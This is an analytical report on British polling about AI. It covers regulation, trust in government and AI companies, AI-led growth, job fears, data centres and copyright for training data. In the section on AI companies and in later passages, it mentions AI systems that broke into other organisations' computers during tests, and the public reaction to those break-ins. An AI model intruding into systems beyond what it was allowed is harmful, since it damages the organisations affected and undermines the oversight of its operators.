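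Delay is a mild drawback, however, and people worried about AI may not see it as a drawback at all. The Ada Lovelace Institute's other questions posed harder trade-offs. Almost three-quarters of respondents accepted that ethical or social objections could justify restricting or banning some uses of AI, even at the expense of economic gains. But "some uses" is easy to agree to, because someone who supports AI in medicine and business might still want to ban a single application, such as fake pornography.

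The institute also asked people whether they agreed that it was important to "keep up with other countries on AI" if this meant lighter rules. Only 38% did, far fewer than agreed to put safety first. People's tendency to agree with statements cannot explain this gap, because it should have raised both figures. If everyone answered both questions, at least 51% agreed with the statement about safety but not the one about keeping up.

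Some of the 62% may have been neutral or unsure about lighter rules rather than opposed to them, and Parker gives no figure for disagreement. At least 27% must have agreed with both statements, although one puts safety before speed and the other accepts lighter rules to keep pace. Their views may depend on which rules a government proposes to relax.

A question about British AI companies has a similar problem. Parker reports that fewer than a quarter of respondents disagreed that the government should prioritise these companies, even if that meant not using more powerful foreign products. She takes this as evidence that sovereignty matters to the public, but without the share who agreed, the figure shows only that few people objected.

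These questions leave out several drawbacks that opponents of regulation emphasise, including later access to new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Smith blames regulatory friction and argues that Britain needs quick access to the best models to defend itself against cyberattacks. The figures are a reason to ask people about delays, though they do not show how many more delays a frontier AI law would cause.

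A law could also cost Britain investment. None of the questions Parker quotes asks whether people would still support a law if an AI company cancelled a British data centre or moved jobs abroad. That might never happen, but a fair question could describe it as a risk and also give the argument for the law.

### Are the questions leading?

Critics can reasonably complain that the sponsors made agreement easy. Most people want products to be safe, and they may first hear of the issue when asked about a new law. ControlAI describes one of its questions as comparing "the current unregulated approach" with a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers". If the questionnaire used similar language, it made the first option sound negligent and implied that the second would work. Calling the current approach "unregulated" would also have been misleading, because existing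 laws on data protection and discrimination apply to AI.

Neither ControlAI nor the Ada Lovelace Institute appears to have replied publicly to this criticism, but each has made an argument that could be part of a reply. Parker presents her institute's questions as trade-offs, and several do include a downside. Miotti says Britain need not sacrifice growth, because it could adopt "narrow, targeted, surgical AI regulation" of the most powerful models instead of the sweeping rules that many in the industry blame for holding back European technology.

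If Miotti is right, a question that warned of slower growth would be leading. But whether narrow rules would slow growth much is disputed, so a sponsor should not assume they wouldn't by leaving the warning out. YouGov could show the warning to a random half of a sample and Miotti's answer to the other half, then compare the results.

The best evidence that the sponsors did not manufacture the public's support is the government's Public Engagement Survey, in which 80% agreed that legislation was needed to make AI systems safer. That figure is probably too high as well, but DSIT was promoting AI at the time and had no obvious reason to exaggerate demand for a law.

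### Is policy out of step with the public?

In December 2025, when Starmer was prime minister, Nuala Polo, the Ada Lovelace Institute's UK public policy lead, described "a major misalignment" between what people wanted and what the government offered, CIR Magazine reported. The claim was largely fair at the time. Labour had promised binding regulation of the most powerful models, and large majorities supported rules of that general kind, but ministers had not introduced a bill.

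Parker overstated her evidence when she wrote that the public had "never wanted regulation more". She based this on a rise to 72% in the share of people who said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, which is not the same as wanting a law.

The claim is harder to apply to Burnham's government. The cyber bill's new clause would create powers to inspect and test AI systems, and testing is among the most popular measures in the polls. The clause is narrower than a general law on frontier AI, but few respondents can have had a view on whether such powers belong in a cyber security bill or a separate act. Most respondents probably care more about whether someone can stop a dangerous model.

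The government opposes Sobel's bill on superintelligence, but 60% of people supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in the only British poll on a similar proposal. Even if support fell by ten points after respondents heard the arguments against a ban, the public would be evenly split. But the poll is nearly two years old and comes from the group that drafted the bill, so it is weak evidence of public support for a permanent ban.

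People who favour faster adoption also cite public opinion. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, argues that the government is right to emphasise the benefits of AI, and presents public trust as a way to speed up its use. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks binding rules would create that trust. Polls on support for regulation cannot settle this disagreement because they measure what people want from a law, not how they would behave once it existed.

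Pollsters also do not seem to have asked whether the public agrees with Burnham's choice to seek international principles first. Someone who supports mandatory testing might want a British law immediately, or might accept a year's wait for rules that also bind American and Chinese companies.

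## Whom do Britons trust to oversee the AI companies?

Britons trust the NHS, academics and regulators far more than they trust ministers or technology companies. They have especially little confidence in the government's ability to control AI. In the December 2025 survey behind *UK Compass*, 18% of adults had any trust in the government to do this, but 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe.

### Trust in institutions

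The widest set of ratings comes from PADAI, the government's tracker. In the summer of 2024 DSIT asked people how far they generally trusted various organisations "to act in your best interest". The question did not mention AI. These are the shares who trusted each one:

- the NHS, 85%
- academic researchers, 76%
- banks, 68%
- pharmaceutical researchers, 68%
- regulators, 67%
- the government, 38%
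- social media companies, 33%

Regulators and the NHS are both part of the state, so people evidently don't distrust the state as a whole. "The government" probably made them think of ministers. The same people rated every organisation, so at least 29% trusted regulators but not the government. However, they may have been thinking of food or energy regulators, and Britain has no equivalent for frontier AI.

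Trust in the government had risen from 31% in 2023. Interviews began 11 days after the 2024 general election, so some of the rise may have come from goodwill towards a new government.

People with few digital skills trusted every organisation less. Only 42% trusted academic researchers and 6% trusted social media companies. The sample was small, but the 34-point gap in trust in academics is too large to be chance. The AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on its scientists' reputation, which may count for less with this group.

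In the Public Engagement Survey of 2025–26, DSIT found that 73% of adults thought scientists should take an active role in informing debates about public policy. This does not show that they want scientists to decide which AI models a company may release.

Trust in an institution does not always extend to its use of AI. The NHS had the highest rating in PADAI, but in YouGov's December 2025 poll, 18% trusted AI in the health sector and 48% distrusted it.

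### Trust in the AI companies

Social media companies are an imperfect stand-in for AI developers, though Meta is both. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about a broader category in its late-2025 poll, and Parker reports that 51% of respondents did not trust large technology companies, "including social media companies", to act in the public interest.

By the autumn of 2026, YouGov was asking about AI companies specifically. Its *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had a negative opinion of them, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five were not fans of the AI giants.

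YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a daily question from 25 September, asked how much confidence people had in AI companies "to be able to control their models" and prevent their use "to hack confidential data". This is a question about competence, and someone who resents AI developers for threatening jobs may still believe that their engineers know how to control a model.

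This question combines two problems. A company might keep a model under control but fail to notice a customer using it for crime, so a respondent who is confident that companies can control their models but not that they can detect misuse, or the reverse, has no good way to answer. The question is also about ability, so it misses people who think the companies could control their models but won't spend the money.

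YouGov also asked who bore the most responsibility when AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Most people (56%) said the company that built and deployed the system. Another 14% said individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the organisation whose systems the AI had entered.

In the Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes' 2024 survey, Modhvadia found that as many people made AI companies responsible for safety as chose an independent regulator. The answers on blame help to explain this seemingly odd result. People can hold a company responsible for safety without trusting it, and still want someone independent to check its work.

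Britons seem more confident that AI tools are accurate than that others use them responsibly. The research company Verian surveyed 1,427 adults in Great Britain in December 2025, using a panel that it recruits from randomly selected addresses. According to Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026), 29% were confident that AI tools produced accurate results and 32% were not confident. When asked whether people and organisations were using AI responsibly, 18% were confident and 47% were not.

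Other surveys found different levels of trust in the tools themselves. Enock and Margetts found that between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on subjects such as health, elections and the law. In YouGov's December 2025 poll, only 28% trusted AI to provide information or recommendations, while 42% distrusted it. The questions differed, and most of Enock and Margetts's respondents were graduates with good digital skills. Neither result measures trust in the companies behind the tools.

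### Confidence in the government's ability to oversee AI

Polls on trust in the government over AI give figures from 18% to 41%. Two of the higher figures come from Opinium and the consultancy EY. In a survey for the innovation charity Nesta, Opinium asked more than 2,000 adults about public services (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*). EY (2026) asked about both companies and governments.

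| What people had to judge | Date | Trusted government | Trusted companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing policies to reduce AI's risks (Savanta) | Autumn 2023 | 38% | – |
| Controlling AI (*UK Compass*) | December 2025 | 18% | – |
| Using AI responsibly (Horton) | Published December 2025 | 40% (public sector) | – |
| Managing AI (EY) | Published May 2026 | 41% ("governments") | 43% |

The word "control" probably explains much of the low figure in *UK Compass*. A government could write sensible policies, or use AI carefully in hospitals, and still be unable to control a technology that American and Chinese companies develop. Many people who trust ministers with those easier tasks could reasonably doubt their ability to control AI.

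EY asked about governments in general, which might include ones that respondents think more capable than their own. Its respondents may also have been relatively keen on AI, since 74% had used it in the previous six months. However, that figure includes everyday uses such as planning a driving route. The two-point gap between companies and governments is too small to show that people prefer either.

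Doubts about the government's competence go back to at least October 2023, under Sunak, when YouGov found that only about one in seven people were confident that governments could regulate AI. The *UK Compass* survey found similarly low confidence two years later under Starmer. The questions were worded differently, so the polls can't show whether confidence rose or fell, but they suggest that the doubts aren't only about one party. All the figures in the table predate Burnham's government.

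People can doubt the government and still prefer it to business in some roles. In DSIT's Public Engagement Survey, 72% were comfortable with the government using data to uncover patterns and trends, compared with 54% for businesses. But when the question was about using data to make better decisions and deliver services, the figure was 77% for both.

### What people doubt about the government

Someone might distrust the government on AI because they think ministers don't understand the technology, Parliament is too slow to keep up, or the companies have too much influence. Each doubt calls for a different remedy. More technical staff would help ministers understand AI, but would do little about lobbying.

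The polls are most informative about the technology sector's influence on government. Parker reports that 84% of respondents were concerned about the government putting the sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, though the question itself suggested this concern to them.

Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, the full report on the December 2025 survey, also emphasises influence, arguing that people think the government is able to act but fear that industry has captured it. His survey figures do not support the first claim. When asked about the government's *ability* to control AI, 48% said they did not trust it at all.

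Stone's evidence for regulatory capture comes mainly from focus groups. A civil servant complained that people from frontier AI labs, and from think tanks those labs fund, dominated the government's advisory structures. An NHS clinician said the technology industry had written Labour's position. These participants knew far more about policymaking than most voters, so their explanation may not be typical.

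There is less evidence on whether Britons think government understands AI and can keep pace with it. An NHS data analyst told a focus group that the people who sign contracts for AI don't always understand it, but this was a criticism of purchasing, not of regulation. In the survey, 65% thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly. Those who said too fast may believe that government can't keep pace, but they could also think AI is moving too fast for schools or workers.

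None of these results shows how many people have heard of AISI, the government body with the most technical knowledge. Support for mandatory testing by the institute doesn't measure awareness of it, because people can approve of a body they have just read about. The institute has also changed its name, which may have made it harder to remember.

An awareness question would also need a check against bluffing, like the made-up "neural turbines" in PADAI's first wave. A pollster could list AISI beside a fictitious institute with a similarly official name, then compare how many people said they recognised each.

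### Why people want regulation from a government they doubt

In the *UK Compass* survey, 85% wanted stronger laws and 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 65% held both views, so the apparent contradiction is not just a result of combining polls with different respondents.

People can doubt the government and still want it to oversee the companies, because they may be choosing the better of two poor options. When asked to choose, 78% of respondents preferred giving the government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, and 10% preferred letting the companies manage safety voluntarily. At least 58% must have chosen government powers despite doubting the government's ability to control AI. A policy researcher in one of the focus groups explained that "the only entity that can make rules is government".

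However, the wording may have widened the gap. *UK Compass* describes a choice between saying that companies "should be trusted" and saying that the government should have powers. People who trust neither companies nor the government could accept the second option more easily. The result might have been closer if the options had been to trust companies or to trust the government.

A person may think no government can control AI as a whole but still think a court could fine a company for hiding an accident. In YouGov's poll after the break-ins, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI caused. Liability depends on courts and on people willing to sue, and requires much less technical foresight from ministers than controlling AI as a whole.

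### An independent body, or just an approved word?

These results may mean that people want an independent body because they trust neither ministers nor companies. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of American and British polls, partly supports this reading. It found broad support for regulation, but little trust in either technology companies or governments to implement it effectively on their own. GovAI's review, *What does the public think about AI?*, also found support for governing AI, but trust was often only low to middling.

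PADAI's ratings of regulators and the government suggest the same, as does the strong support for independent regulation in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll. But people do not seem to insist on independence. In YouGov's poll on preventing further break-ins, 61% supported stricter government regulation of testing and only 42% supported independent audits before deployment. If distrust of ministers were the main reason for wanting regulation, independent audits should have had more support.

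Some respondents may have taken "government regulation" to mean an independent regulator, or "third-party auditing" to mean accountancy. Even so, the result suggests that many people care more about having someone outside the company enforce the rules than about keeping ministers out of enforcement.

A more sceptical reading is that people endorse "regulation" because the word sounds good, without expecting much from it. Public First's 2024 survey gives this some support. According to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), 70% favoured holding AI companies legally accountable for harm, but 56% thought policymakers should be cautious about new laws to avoid unintended consequences. At least 26% therefore agreed with both. People can endorse both accountability and caution because each sounds sensible, without having decided how to balance them.

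People evidently distinguish between rules that companies set for themselves and rules that someone else can enforce, so the word "regulation" alone can't explain the polls. Only 24% supported industry self-regulation in YouGov's poll, even though the name includes that word. In *UK Compass*, where the choice named specific powers, 78% chose them.

The sceptical reading is more convincing about what people expect the laws to achieve. Most people who want stronger laws do not trust the government to control AI, so they are unlikely to be certain that the laws would work. They may think a weak safeguard is better than none. To find out, pollsters would have to ask supporters of a law how much difference they expect it to make.

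Low expectations may protect the government from criticism while it has few powers. Only 8% hold the government or regulators mainly responsible for the break-ins. If Parliament gave ministers or a regulator the power to halt a dangerous model, people would have more reason to blame them for failing to use it.

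## Does the public share the government's enthusiasm for AI-led growth?

Most Britons do not share the government's enthusiasm. In mid-2025 about twice as many adults thought AI was a risk to the economy as thought it was an opportunity, and in April 2026 just over half wanted to protect jobs even if that meant weaker growth. People are more welcoming of AI when pollsters ask about using it for a modest task, such as finding potholes.

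### The plan and the case for it

The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Starmer launched on 13 January 2025. Its subtitle promised to boost growth, provide jobs for the future and improve everyday lives. Research Live's *UK creates AI growth plan* describes several of its 50 proposals:

- AI growth zones, where companies would get faster planning permission and the energy connections they need, starting at Culham in Oxfordshire
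- a twenty-fold increase in public computing capacity
- a National Data Library, to make public data more useful for developing AI

The government said it would take forward all 50 recommendations in the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The law firm Taylor Wessing noted that the government had reservations about two of them, a training set of copyright-cleared British media and some immigration reforms. According to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025), the government acknowledged that the plan focused less on safety than on productivity, growth and cheaper public services.

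In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025) called AI the "defining opportunity of our generation". He began with the story of a prison officer whose doctors had used AI to find the blood clot that caused her stroke. In his foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response*, he argued that AI could raise living standards and transform public services, and that Britain had to move fast because the race was speeding up. The government added in its press release that technology firms had committed £14 billion and 13,250 jobs.

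The stroke was a shrewd example, because medical uses of AI are among the most popular. But people can welcome AI that helps doctors find blood clots without wanting a data centre nearby or faster adoption in offices. The promised jobs were also few for a workforce of more than 30 million.

### What people thought of the plan

Opinium's *Public Attitudes to the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, based on a poll taken soon after the launch, reports that 29% supported the plan's expansion of AI across the public sector, 34% opposed it and 37% took neither side. Opinium gives no sample size. With 2,000 respondents, chance would rarely produce a five-point gap, but with 1,000 it would be borderline.

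Trust varied by task:

| Task | Trusted AI to do it |
|---|---|
| Repetitive administrative work | 48% |
| Detecting potholes | 47% |
| Diagnosing breast cancer as quickly as possible | 42% |
| Speeding up planning consultations | 38% |
| Planning lessons | 31% |
| Identifying pain in patients who cannot communicate | 26% |

For every task in the table, fewer than half the public trusted AI to do it. The figure for breast cancer is less than half the 86% who told the Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes that AI would be beneficial for assessing cancer risk. The questions differed, though, and someone may find AI useful when a doctor checks its work but not trust it to make the diagnosis.

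People also cared who supplied the technology. In the Opinium poll, 42% wanted the government to use mainly or only British companies, while 4% preferred mostly or entirely foreign ones. Only 14% trusted foreign AI companies to keep public-sector data secure. That is awkward for a plan to modernise public services quickly, because most companies with the best models are foreign.

### Data centres

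More computing power requires more data centres, and support for building them ranges from about 30% to 69%. The highest figure comes from a YouGov survey for the consultancy Cavendish, in which 69% supported new data centres nationally and 56% supported them in their own area (DataCentreNews UK, *Gen Z most wary of local data centres despite UK support*, 2026). Supporters of local data centres most often cited new jobs, but in *What people really think about data centres*, Cavendish asks whether that support is fragile, because data centres create relatively few jobs directly.

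The lowest figure comes from a Public First survey of 15 countries. BizPac Review's *Americans really don’t want new AI data centers, poll suggests* (2026), relaying a Financial Times story, reports that about 30% of British voters supported building more *AI* data centres.

The mention of AI probably explains part of the gap. The communications firm SEC Newgate (2026) found that people could not separate data centres from their feelings about AI, and advised caution about linking the two. It also found that four in ten would not accept more data centres in their area even if they were essential. Compare the Cloud's *89% of UK adults know little about data centres* lists the main worries in the same research as power use (67%), cyber security (66%) and pressure on water (55%).

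Computer Weekly reported that 77% of respondents to a Savanta poll for the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels would support further data centres only if new renewable energy came with them. Because their support is conditional, they should not all be counted as supporters or all as opponents.

Focaldata's *Data centres have a black box problem* reports that only 20% of 1,000 adults said they knew what a data centre was and could explain what it did. Focaldata concluded that the public had not really formed a view and was not hostile. That would also explain why small changes in question wording produce such different results.

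### The Tony Blair Institute survey

The Tony Blair Institute supports faster adoption, yet its own survey found little public enthusiasm for the economic case. Ipsos interviewed 3,727 adults for the institute from 30 May to 4 June 2025, using a panel recruited from randomly selected addresses. Gilbert and Zandermann report that 39% saw AI mainly as a risk for the economy and 20% mainly as an opportunity. Even more, 59%, saw it as a risk for national security.

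People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on them personally. Among those aged 45 to 54, for example, 29% saw AI mainly as a personal risk and 27% mainly as an opportunity. Fewer than 2% of workers expected AI to take their job within 12 months.

The institute's main argument is that people's views of AI are linked to whether they use it. Among people in work, 56% of those who had not used generative AI in the past year thought it was a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. Weekly users were still 20% more likely to see AI as an opportunity for society after adjusting for age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity.

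Gilbert and Zandermann accept that this relationship may be circular, because people who like AI are more likely to use it. But they also suggest that adoption could create its own momentum, which would require using AI to improve people's opinion of it. National trends offer little support for that. In mid-2025 only 23% of workers used generative AI weekly at work, and 19% of adults used it regularly in their personal lives. Weekly use has since spread to about half of Britons, yet more people now tell the ONS that AI will not benefit them. Using AI may still have reassured some people, while fears about jobs alarmed a larger number.

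The paper recommends that the government win people over by concentrating on uses that matter to them, testing these in real services and publishing the results, rather than by advertising. It also recommends that ministers fill gaps in the law while continuing to leave most regulation to the bodies that oversee each sector.

### Jobs and the King's College London study

Public resistance to the promise of AI-led growth is strongest over jobs. In April 2026, Opinium surveyed four groups for King's College London: 2,000 members of the public aged 16 or over, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with more than ten employees. The table shows the percentage of each group that gave each answer.

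| | Public | Young people | Students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI | 69 | 69 | 68 | 63 |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57 | 56 | 55 | 37 |
| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22 | 28 | 34 | 10 |
| Regulate AI companies closely, even if that slows development | 66 | 57 | 63 | 66 |
| Government should guarantee retraining for displaced workers | 53 | 51 | 56 | 51 |

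The first question presupposed job losses and measured only how much they worried people, so the second is better evidence that people expect them. Only 17% of the public thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminated, compared with 49% of employers.

When asked about unrest, 22% of the public expected job losses from AI to cause it, 31% thought AI would eliminate jobs too slowly to cause it, 16% thought new jobs would appear quickly enough for society to adapt, and 31% did not know. Just over half therefore expected AI to eliminate jobs, much as in the earlier question, but most of them did not expect unrest.

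King's College London's press release, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), opens by reporting that half of people think AI's impact will be worse than a normal recession. This omits an important condition. Respondents were asked what the consequences would be if AI led to widespread job losses, so someone who considered such losses unlikely could still have chosen that answer.

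As in other surveys, workers were less worried about themselves, with 38% worried that AI would replace their own job and 55% not worried. Graduate workers were more worried than non-graduates (45% to 34%), which fits the common prediction that AI will affect office work most.

The employers' answers suggest these fears are reasonable. Of those whose organisations used AI, 22% had cut jobs or reduced hiring because of it. Half of all employers said that if AI meant they needed fewer staff, they would see that as a straightforward business decision or a positive step for efficiency.

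The study also helps explain why talk of growth persuades so few people. Almost two-thirds of the public (65%) thought AI's economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% thought society would share them fairly. Most employers using AI (86%) reported better productivity, but workers have little reason to be excited by that if AI has not raised their pay. Of the employers reporting gains, 14% had raised pay or bonuses and 41% had spent some of the gains on more technology, though only 11% had returned money to the owners.

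### Better or slower?

The study's leaders interpreted its findings differently. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist who directs the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said in the press release that people were "asking us to do it better", not to slow AI down, and that they wanted more of these tools. Bobby Duffy, who directs the university's Policy Institute, thought people's instinct was to move more carefully, with majorities favouring regulation and protecting jobs over fast adoption.

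Simperl's point about the questions is reasonable. Respondents could accept slower development as a result of regulation without wanting it. Many of the 66% might welcome rules that prevented harm without any delay.

But the answers fit Duffy's reading better. Almost half of the public (48%) would rather avoid AI-based technologies, and only 27% thought AI would improve their lives, which gives little support to Simperl's view that there is demand for more tools. Her description does fit male students, 57% of whom expected AI to improve their lives. The *UK Compass* survey did ask about pace, and most respondents thought AI was developing too fast. Many people seem to want AI done both better and more slowly.

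### When people have to choose between growth and safety

Several polls have made people choose between two options, each with a drawback. The table shows the results for the general public.

| Choice | Cautious option | Speed or growth |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and safety first, or rapid innovation (Survation, 2023) | 71% | 12% |
| Close regulation of AI companies, or freedom to develop AI as fast as possible (King's, 2026) | 66% | 13% |
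| Protect jobs and working conditions, or encourage AI to boost growth (King's, 2026) | 53% | 22% |
| Tax companies that replace workers to fund retraining, or let them adopt AI without extra taxes (King's, 2026) | 53% | 21% |

More people chose the cautious option on every question, but the margin was smaller when the question was about jobs or money. About five people wanted close regulation for each person who wanted companies free to develop AI quickly. When protecting jobs meant weaker economic growth, the cautious option led by about 2.4 to one. King's gives the share who would protect jobs as 55% in a headline and 53% in the chart below it, but only 53% adds up to 100% with the other answers.

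Employers were almost evenly divided on that question, with 48% for protecting jobs and 47% for growth. They were as keen as the public on regulating AI companies, perhaps because most employers buy AI rather than develop it, and customers often like strict rules for their suppliers. They were more hesitant about the retraining tax, which they might have to pay themselves, with 49% in favour and 43% against.

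Diffusion found even larger margins in its survey of 2,774 adults. On six choices between safety and economic opportunity, people chose safety by between three to one and seven to one. The subjects included child safety, digital ID and access to NHS data, so "safety" meant very different things in different questions. People who put children's protection before profit have not necessarily chosen slower growth for the whole economy.

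None of these questions put a figure on the loss. "Weaker growth" could mean a slightly smaller pay rise or years of stagnation, and some of the 53% might change their minds if they knew which. The option in favour of growth was also vague, since it didn't specify how many jobs would be "lost or changed".

### A brake on growth or a condition of trust?

All the questions in that table assume a trade-off between caution and speed. Supporters of regulation often reject that assumption, because they think people and businesses will use AI more once somebody has checked that it is safe. Pollsters can therefore describe the same law as slowing AI down or as giving people the confidence to use it.

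Support for regulation differs surprisingly little between two surveys that framed it differently. In the Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes' 2024 survey, which presented laws as a reassurance, 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. In the King's survey, 66% chose regulation even when warned that it could slow innovation. The surveys had different samples and formats, so the six-point gap can't measure the effect of the warning, but support clearly remains high despite it.

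Lighter rules get more support when they are presented as a way to compete. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 poll, 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries even if that meant lighter rules, compared with the 13% who chose freedom for AI companies in the King's survey. Part of the difference is probably because people tend to agree with a statement presented on its own. But "keeping up" also sounds more responsible than developing AI as fast as possible at the risk of unintended harm, which is how King's described the alternative to regulation.

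The best argument for moving fast is that delay also harms people, though its victims are harder to identify. A patient whose cancer a new system would have caught earlier will never know that a rule delayed the system. Slower growth leaves less money for hospitals, and voters mention the NHS and the economy far more often than AI. If American and Chinese companies develop the technology anyway, Britain could give up many of the benefits and still face most of the dangers.

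Gilbert and Zandermann add that the fair test for an AI system is whether it improves on an imperfect status quo, not whether it is error-free. They also warn that misinformed fears can produce unnecessarily restrictive laws. They cite Germany, which decided to close its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima disaster, and say the decision increased the country's reliance on fossil fuels and raised electricity prices.

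The opposing argument, that regulation would encourage adoption, is also about gaining AI's benefits. A doctor's surgery or police force cannot examine a frontier model for itself, so it may not use one until a regulator has examined it. Parker cites a study in which a large majority of GPs saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. She also reports that many police forces have been reluctant to use newer biometric technology without a clear legal framework, and that major insurers want to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. If she is right, the absence of rules is already slowing adoption.

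Fukushima can also support her side, since the accident did more to turn German policy against nuclear power than any safety rule had. A serious AI failure in a hospital could set back adoption for years, so preventing one might be worth some initial delay.

Public opinion gives the trust argument only partial support. Among people who distrusted AI in public services, Opinium found that 41% would trust it more if it proved accurate and reliable, while 30% mentioned strong regulation and accountability. Reassurance that AI would not replace people's jobs was mentioned as often as regulation. Millions of people also started using chatbots without waiting for a law, so people evidently don't need regulation before they will adopt every kind of AI.

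When King's asked employers what was stopping their organisations from using AI more widely, 36% chose risks such as errors and bias, 29% the cost and 24% regulatory or legal concerns. The last group could include employers who find the existing rules a burden and employers who want clearer ones.

Each argument is probably right about some uses of AI. A firm that wants help with its emails doesn't much need a regulator's approval, and requiring it would mostly cause delay. For diagnosis or policing, where mistakes are serious and buyers can't easily check the product, rules are more likely to increase adoption. Most of the polls cover "AI" as a whole, so they can't show which uses people think need regulation.

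### What changed under Burnham

Burnham's government changed the emphasis of AI policy more than its aim. At the start of July 2026, before he took office, UnHerd (2026) cited a Financial Times report that his team planned to move away from what it called a "US-centric model" of AI strategy. An opinion article in Computer Weekly argued that he might be closer to the public on AI than Starmer had been, but questioned whether a strategy based on "making tech work for people" would be radical enough. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, reported that his team did not see AI as a priority in itself and was trying to fit it into its wider plans.

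The clearest statement of the new approach to growth came in October. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the chancellor, John Healey, promised "a distinctively British approach to AI" that would not leave workers behind and would spread the benefits of AI-enabled growth across the country. The package included:

- £165 million to detect and counter biological threats
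- an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute
- an additional £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies
- £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and how Britain should prepare

This put much more weight on security and on people's fears about work than Starmer's launch did. The Treasury also said that protecting against cyberattacks and biological threats would give investors confidence and encourage adoption, which is close to the argument that people will trust AI only if it is safe. Spending on British firms and chip design fits the preference for domestic suppliers that Opinium found.

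The government still wants AI to boost the economy and speed up public services. Its concern for workers was not entirely new. The Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) makes independent recommendations for faster adoption "with a pro-worker approach". The government first published it in June, while Starmer was still prime minister, and updated it in November.

The £10 million a year for jobs is also small compared with what the public wants. Studying the effects of AI is a sensible first step, but 53% of the public told King's that the government should guarantee retraining and support for everyone whose job AI displaces. That would cost far more, even if only a small fraction of the job losses people expect happened.

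## What did Britons think about AI companies training on copyrighted work?

In polls published since late 2024, about seven in ten people said AI companies should pay for creators' work or get permission before training on it. Starmer's government had proposed letting companies use the work unless its owner objected. It dropped that plan in March 2026, after a long fight in Parliament, and has not yet replaced it.

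### How training involves copying

To build a language model, a developer first collects billions of pieces of text, much of it by running programs that download web pages automatically. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the developer then removes duplicates and harmful material, breaks the text into words or parts of words, and represents them as numbers. During training, the model predicts missing words and gradually improves. The trained model mostly stores statistical patterns, but the developer had to copy the text to produce them.

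Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies a work normally needs the owner's permission. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, so a second journalist can report the same facts. A developer that downloads the article copies the wording as well as the facts.

Faegre Drinker's *Copyright and AI in the UK* (2026) advises developers that unlicensed copying during training infringes British copyright unless an exception applies. British law has exceptions for some temporary copies and for data mining (using software to find patterns in large amounts of material). The data mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company building a chatbot for sale cannot rely on it.

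That protection has a large gap, because the law of the country where the copying happens normally applies. Many developers train their models in the United States and argue that American law permits the copying as "fair use", a question courts there are still deciding in dozens of cases. British law may therefore do little to help a British novelist whose book a company copied in California.

British courts have not settled the matter either. The picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London but dropped many of its most interesting claims at trial. In March, DLA Piper (2026) expected any appeal against the High Court's judgment to be many months away.

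### What the government proposed

On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on changing copyright law. It preferred a new exception that would let companies copy works for AI training unless the owner had opted out, along with measures to make developers more open about what they used. The European Union already has a similar exception, under which owners of online works who want to opt out must do so in a form that software can read.

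Existing law requires a developer to find the owner of a work and agree a licence, but the proposed opt-out would have required the owner to refuse in advance. A newspaper can put a refusal in its website's code, but an illustrator can't easily do the same for copies of her drawings on other people's sites. Many in the creative industries told the government that an opt-out would be impractical.

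The main argument for the exception was international competition. Japan and Singapore have exceptions that can cover AI training, and developers have a reason to work where the law is most permissive. Ministers hoped that clearer and looser rules would help AI firms in Britain, in line with the growth plan Starmer launched the following month. But some AI companies and researchers also disliked the proposal, because it was still stricter than the rules elsewhere and so might not attract anyone.

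### The fight over the Data (Use and Access) Bill

While the consultation was open, Parliament was considering a bill about data sharing. In January 2025 Baroness Kidron, a film-maker and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment that would make the operators of AI models disclose information about their training data, according to *UK Passes Data Bill Without Controversial AI Copyright Clause* (Jackson, 2025). It was meant to let authors find out whether a company had used their books, so that they could sue or ask for a fee. It would not have banned training or ruled out the exception.

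The Lords backed Kidron, but the government removed the amendment in the Commons in March, as Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues* recounts. A bill normally passes only when both Houses agree on the same text, so for several weeks they sent it back and forth:

- In May the Commons rejected a new version on the grounds that enforcing it could cost public money. PPA (2025), the magazine publishers' trade body, explains that Kidron then changed "must" to "may" so that the government would not have to spend anything. The Lords voted for the change on 19 May.
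- The Commons rejected that version too. The official record, UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), again gives charges on public funds as the only reason.
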